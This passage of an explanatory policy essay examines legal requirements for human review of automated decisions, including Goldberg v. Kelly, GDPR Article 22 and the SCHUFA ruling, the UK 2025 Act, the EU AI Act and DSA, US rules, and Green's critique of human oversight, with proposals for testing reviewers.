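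The Court required a hearing before the payments end. The agency must explain its reasons in advance, and the recipient may speak, present evidence, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer. The official in charge must not have taken part in the original decision, must rely only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and must give reasons. Written statements were not enough, partly because many recipients could not write well and partly because a speaker can respond to whatever seems to worry the official.

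Justice Black predicted in dissent that agencies would react by investigating applicants for longer before paying them anything. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let the government stop disability benefits before a hearing. It told judges to weigh how much the person stands to lose, how often the existing procedure goes wrong, how much another safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost. An American agency with HMRC's record on Child Benefit, where most of the suspended claimants were eligible, would struggle to defend its procedure under this test.

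### When is a decision "solely" automated?

*Goldberg* protects welfare recipients whether or not the agency uses software. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies as well as public bodies, but only for decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on people or affect them about as seriously. It gives people the right not to be subject to such decisions.

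Three exceptions allow an organisation to automate a decision: if this is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it and protects people's rights. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Benefit agencies usually rely on a law, so the safeguards vary by country.

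A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having someone else make the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, had given a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described the method in broad terms and withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

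The question was whether a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22. Nobody disputed that software had produced the score or that refusing credit was serious enough for the article to apply (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If the score was not a decision, the woman could not get a full explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

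The court ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise companies could avoid Article 22 by calling the score a preparatory step, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court relied on the German judges' account of what lenders do. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary from the barristers' chambers Cloisters, quotes the court's observation that a low score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

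An agency therefore can't escape Article 22 just by having an employee review the score before deciding a claim. But it is hard to prove that the employee draws strongly on the score. The Dane County judge, for example, usually agreed with the bail tool but would have made most of the same decisions without it. Measuring this reliance requires finding out what staff would have decided without the software.

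The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early draft by the member states left the change out. The member states have since agreed on a negotiating position for the wider package, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

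### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions, although tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's health or ethnicity. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it, so human review now in effect comes after the decision instead of before it.

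The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". An agency that relied on an employee's approval, as HMRC did over Child Benefit, would now have to show that its employees contributed meaningfully to the decision. That would be difficult if they had only a travel record and an instruction to suspend the benefit.

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already advised in 2020 that a decision still fell under Article 22 if a person merely "rubber-stamped" it. In this guidance, which Green discusses, the regulator said reviewers should have the authority to disagree and should consider all relevant information. It also warned that a decision may count as automated if reviewers agree with the software too often, although a low override rate is poor evidence by itself.

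### Designing software for oversight

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that build "high-risk" systems and the organisations that use them. These systems include software for hiring staff, assessing credit and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The system's design must also help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since a warning about discrimination had little apparent effect in the experiment by the Commission's research centre.

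Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each confirmed it. But this requirement does not apply to policing, border control, migration or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate. A mistaken match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

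None of these requirements applies yet. A few days before they were due to start on 2 August 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to most high-risk systems, including those for benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are finished.

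Public authorities have longer, until 2 August 2030, to bring systems they already use into compliance. A benefit agency that introduces a covered fraud model in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for almost three years before it had to comply with the Act.

The amendment also weakened the general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. Those that use high-risk systems must still assign oversight to competent people, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

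### Complaints to platforms

Content filters are not on the AI Act's high-risk list, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers them. The DSA lets a platform's software remove a post without human review. Article 20 requires all but small companies to accept complaints, free of charge, for at least six months after they remove a post or refuse to remove one that someone reported.

Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not decide them by automated means alone. For users in the EU, this should rule out what happened to the video of a strike in Gaza, when Meta's software rejected an appeal against its own decision. But staff can supervise a decision without making it themselves. A platform could argue that one employee is supervising a language model that answers thousands of complaints a day, and Article 20 does not limit how many complaints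 one person can supervise.

### American public bodies

In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI systems. The output of these systems is a main basis for decisions with serious effects, such as whether someone receives a benefit. Agencies must test the systems before use, train the people who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also offer the people affected a timely human review and an appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, but an agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement.

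Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review" by people with the authority to change the outcome. Spatola cites a policy brief on Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana, which are combining human review with public inventories of AI systems and assessments of their effects. Canada's federal government goes further than most. Its directive requires a person to make the final decision when the impact is high or very high.

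### Who checks the reviewers?

| Rule | When a person must act | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| *Goldberg v. Kelly* | Before welfare payments end | Courts, if a recipient sues |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Usually after the decision, on request | Data protection authorities and courts |
| UK Act of 2025 | After the decision, on request | Information Commissioner and courts |
| AI Act, Article 14 | While the system is running | National market surveillance authorities |
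| DSA, Article 20 | When a user complains | National regulators, and the European Commission for the largest platforms |
| OMB memorandum | During use and, where appropriate, on appeal | Mainly the agency itself |

Enforcement often starts with a complaint, which can take years to resolve, longer than people whose benefits have stopped can wait. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained to the data protection authority in Hesse in October 2018. It rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed. The CJEU ruled in December 2023, more than five years after she complained, and the case still had to go back to the German court.

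The AI Act could make it easier to find problems that no individual can see. Bodies that enforce equality law will be able to obtain documents about high-risk systems through the market surveillance authorities. Under the 2026 amendment, organisations that use AI may also process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An agency could use such data to check whether its software and staff together refuse one group more often than another.

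### Green's objection

Green argues that laws should stop relying on human oversight as the main protection. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms and found three approaches. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasise that staff must have discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concludes that none of the three approaches gives reliable protection.

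Restrictions on solely automated decisions don't apply to many of the most controversial systems, because a judge or caseworker already makes the final decision. They also give agencies a reason to add a reviewer in name only, though the SCHUFA ruling and the new British definition have made that harder since Green wrote. But a right to review afterwards still relies on people the decision has already harmed to request it, and many of them lack the time or knowledge to do so.

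Giving staff discretion helps only if they know when to use it. Green cites research in which people ignored good advice and followed bad. Police officers in London, for example, believed a live facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were right. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, sometimes with the same racial bias as in Kentucky.

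The policies that require "meaningful" review don't define it. They tend to call for reviewers who can override the software, understand it and avoid depending on it. Green argues that people often override software wrongly, that explanations can make them trust bad advice more, and that training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Software can also influence people who don't defer to it. In experiments, judges, law students and members of the public who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations.

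Green also argues that ineffective oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, when sentencing, provided they used discretion and saw a list of warnings about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because courts have no reason to use scores that may not change any sentence, while letting scores change sentences leaves the court's doubts about their accuracy and fairness unresolved.

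A score can inform a decision without dictating it, as it seems to have done for child protection staff in Colorado, so the dilemma is less strict than it appears. But the Wisconsin court had no evidence that judges use scores this way. The 2003 library ruling has the same weakness, because the justices knew little about whether librarians would unblock pages.

Oversight can also shift the blame to junior staff. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief and the companies that supplied the technology blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to buy and use it were more responsible than those who failed to catch one of its mistakes.

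### Approval before adoption

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would make an agency justify a system before using it, starting with whether the use is acceptable at all. Some uses would be illegal however accurate the software or careful the reviewer, and Green thinks facial recognition by police is one of them. For other uses, the software's role would depend on how far the agency can trust it and how much discretion the decision needs.

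| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| More trustworthy software | Software decides all or most cases | People decide, with software only if research shows that it helps |
| Less trustworthy software | People decide, with software only if research shows that it helps | People decide alone |

If people and software are to work together, the agency would have to test them together. Green suggests starting with quick, cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then repeating them with the staff who would do the job. The agency should adopt the software only if these tests suggest that it improves decisions and that staff can oversee it. The agency should then keep monitoring staff overrides, including for racial disparities.

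The agency would also have to publish its case and win approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's permission to use surveillance technology and must first explain their plans at a public meeting. Federal agencies could use the procedure they already follow for new regulations, in which they publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them.

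### What later evidence adds

Green wrote in 2022 that the vast majority of research was against human oversight, but acknowledged that Allegheny County's staff had overridden many mistakes. Later field trials are more favourable to oversight. In Colorado and Dane County, people using a tool seem to have done at least as well as the tool would have done alone. The cases of Michigan's fraud investigators and HMRC's temporary staff are closer to what Green feared.

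So Green's claim is too broad about what people can do, but it is still a valid objection to the laws. Under most of these laws, the Colorado teams and a clerk with a one-line summary would count as the same safeguard. Putting the burden of proof on the agency would distinguish between the two.

The trials also give agencies reason to doubt that testing should start in a laboratory, where participants usually lack the extra information that a caseworker could get from the file or a phone call. An agency that relied on a laboratory test might reject a tool as useful as Colorado's. It could instead test its staff on real closed cases, then run a small live trial. Amsterdam piloted Smart Check on real applications and dropped it when the pilot went badly. That is how Green's approach ought to work, although the city had to expose some applicants to the model to test it.

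Public approval is a weaker safeguard than evidence. It makes leaders answer for their choice when they might otherwise blame the software, as the US government did in the humanities grants case. But an elected body may approve a system that mainly harms people whom voters distrust, such as migrants or benefit claimants. Congress required libraries to use filters. People in the minority would still need courts and an individual right to challenge a decision.

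### A right to be heard

One reply to Green is that human review protects dignity as well as accuracy. Even if software and a caseworker would refuse exactly the same claims, a woman who has lost her income may still be owed a chance to explain herself to someone who can understand her and must answer her. In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court considered the risk of mistakes, but it also connected welfare with the nation's commitment to "the dignity and well-being of all persons". Green accepts part of this, and cites research in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising.

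This argument supports some kinds of review much better than others. A moderator who approves a flag in a queue does nothing for the user's dignity, because the user never speaks to the moderator or learns that there was one. A hearing respects the person's dignity if the official can change the outcome and the person can say something new. The South African court's order to allow fresh evidence in grant appeals mattered because it met the second condition. If the official can only repeat the software's answer, the hearing may be more insulting than an automatic refusal.

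Dignity also doesn't require a person to make every decision. Few people want a hearing before software approves their claim, and a user whose spam filter hides an advertisement loses almost nothing. The argument from dignity is strongest for serious refusals and accusations. Even then, it justifies adding a hearing but doesn't excuse bad software, since an honest claimant would rather not need a hearing.

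### Requiring proof

Another option is to keep human review but require evidence that it works. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, recommended randomised trials as part of the checks that high-risk systems must pass before use. If a system turned out to be biased in a way that human oversight could not prevent, it would be banned in that form. The article describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad advice from an algorithm, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

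Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it does not require such trials or set a test or pass mark. A regulator could reasonably ask a developer to prove that oversight is effective, but a checklist showing that the screen has an override button and the manual mentions automation bias might be enough proof.

A stricter rule could be fairly simple, such as requiring reviewers to catch at least 80 percent of wrongful refusals. An inspector could plant 100 wrong recommendations among a larger number of correct ones, and pass the agency if its reviewers corrected 90 or more. Reviewers who caught only 80 percent on average would pass by luck less than one time in 100. The inspector would also have to count the correct recommendations that reviewers changed, because otherwise reviewers could pass by overriding everything.

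The test would have to use the agency's ordinary staff, files and time limits, because testing a careful reviewer with an hour per case would show little about how a tired one performs with two minutes. Spatola also recommends testing people after they have used a system for a while. An agency that failed the test could give its reviewers more time or better records. Until it passed, the law could bar it from stopping anyone's payments based on a flag.
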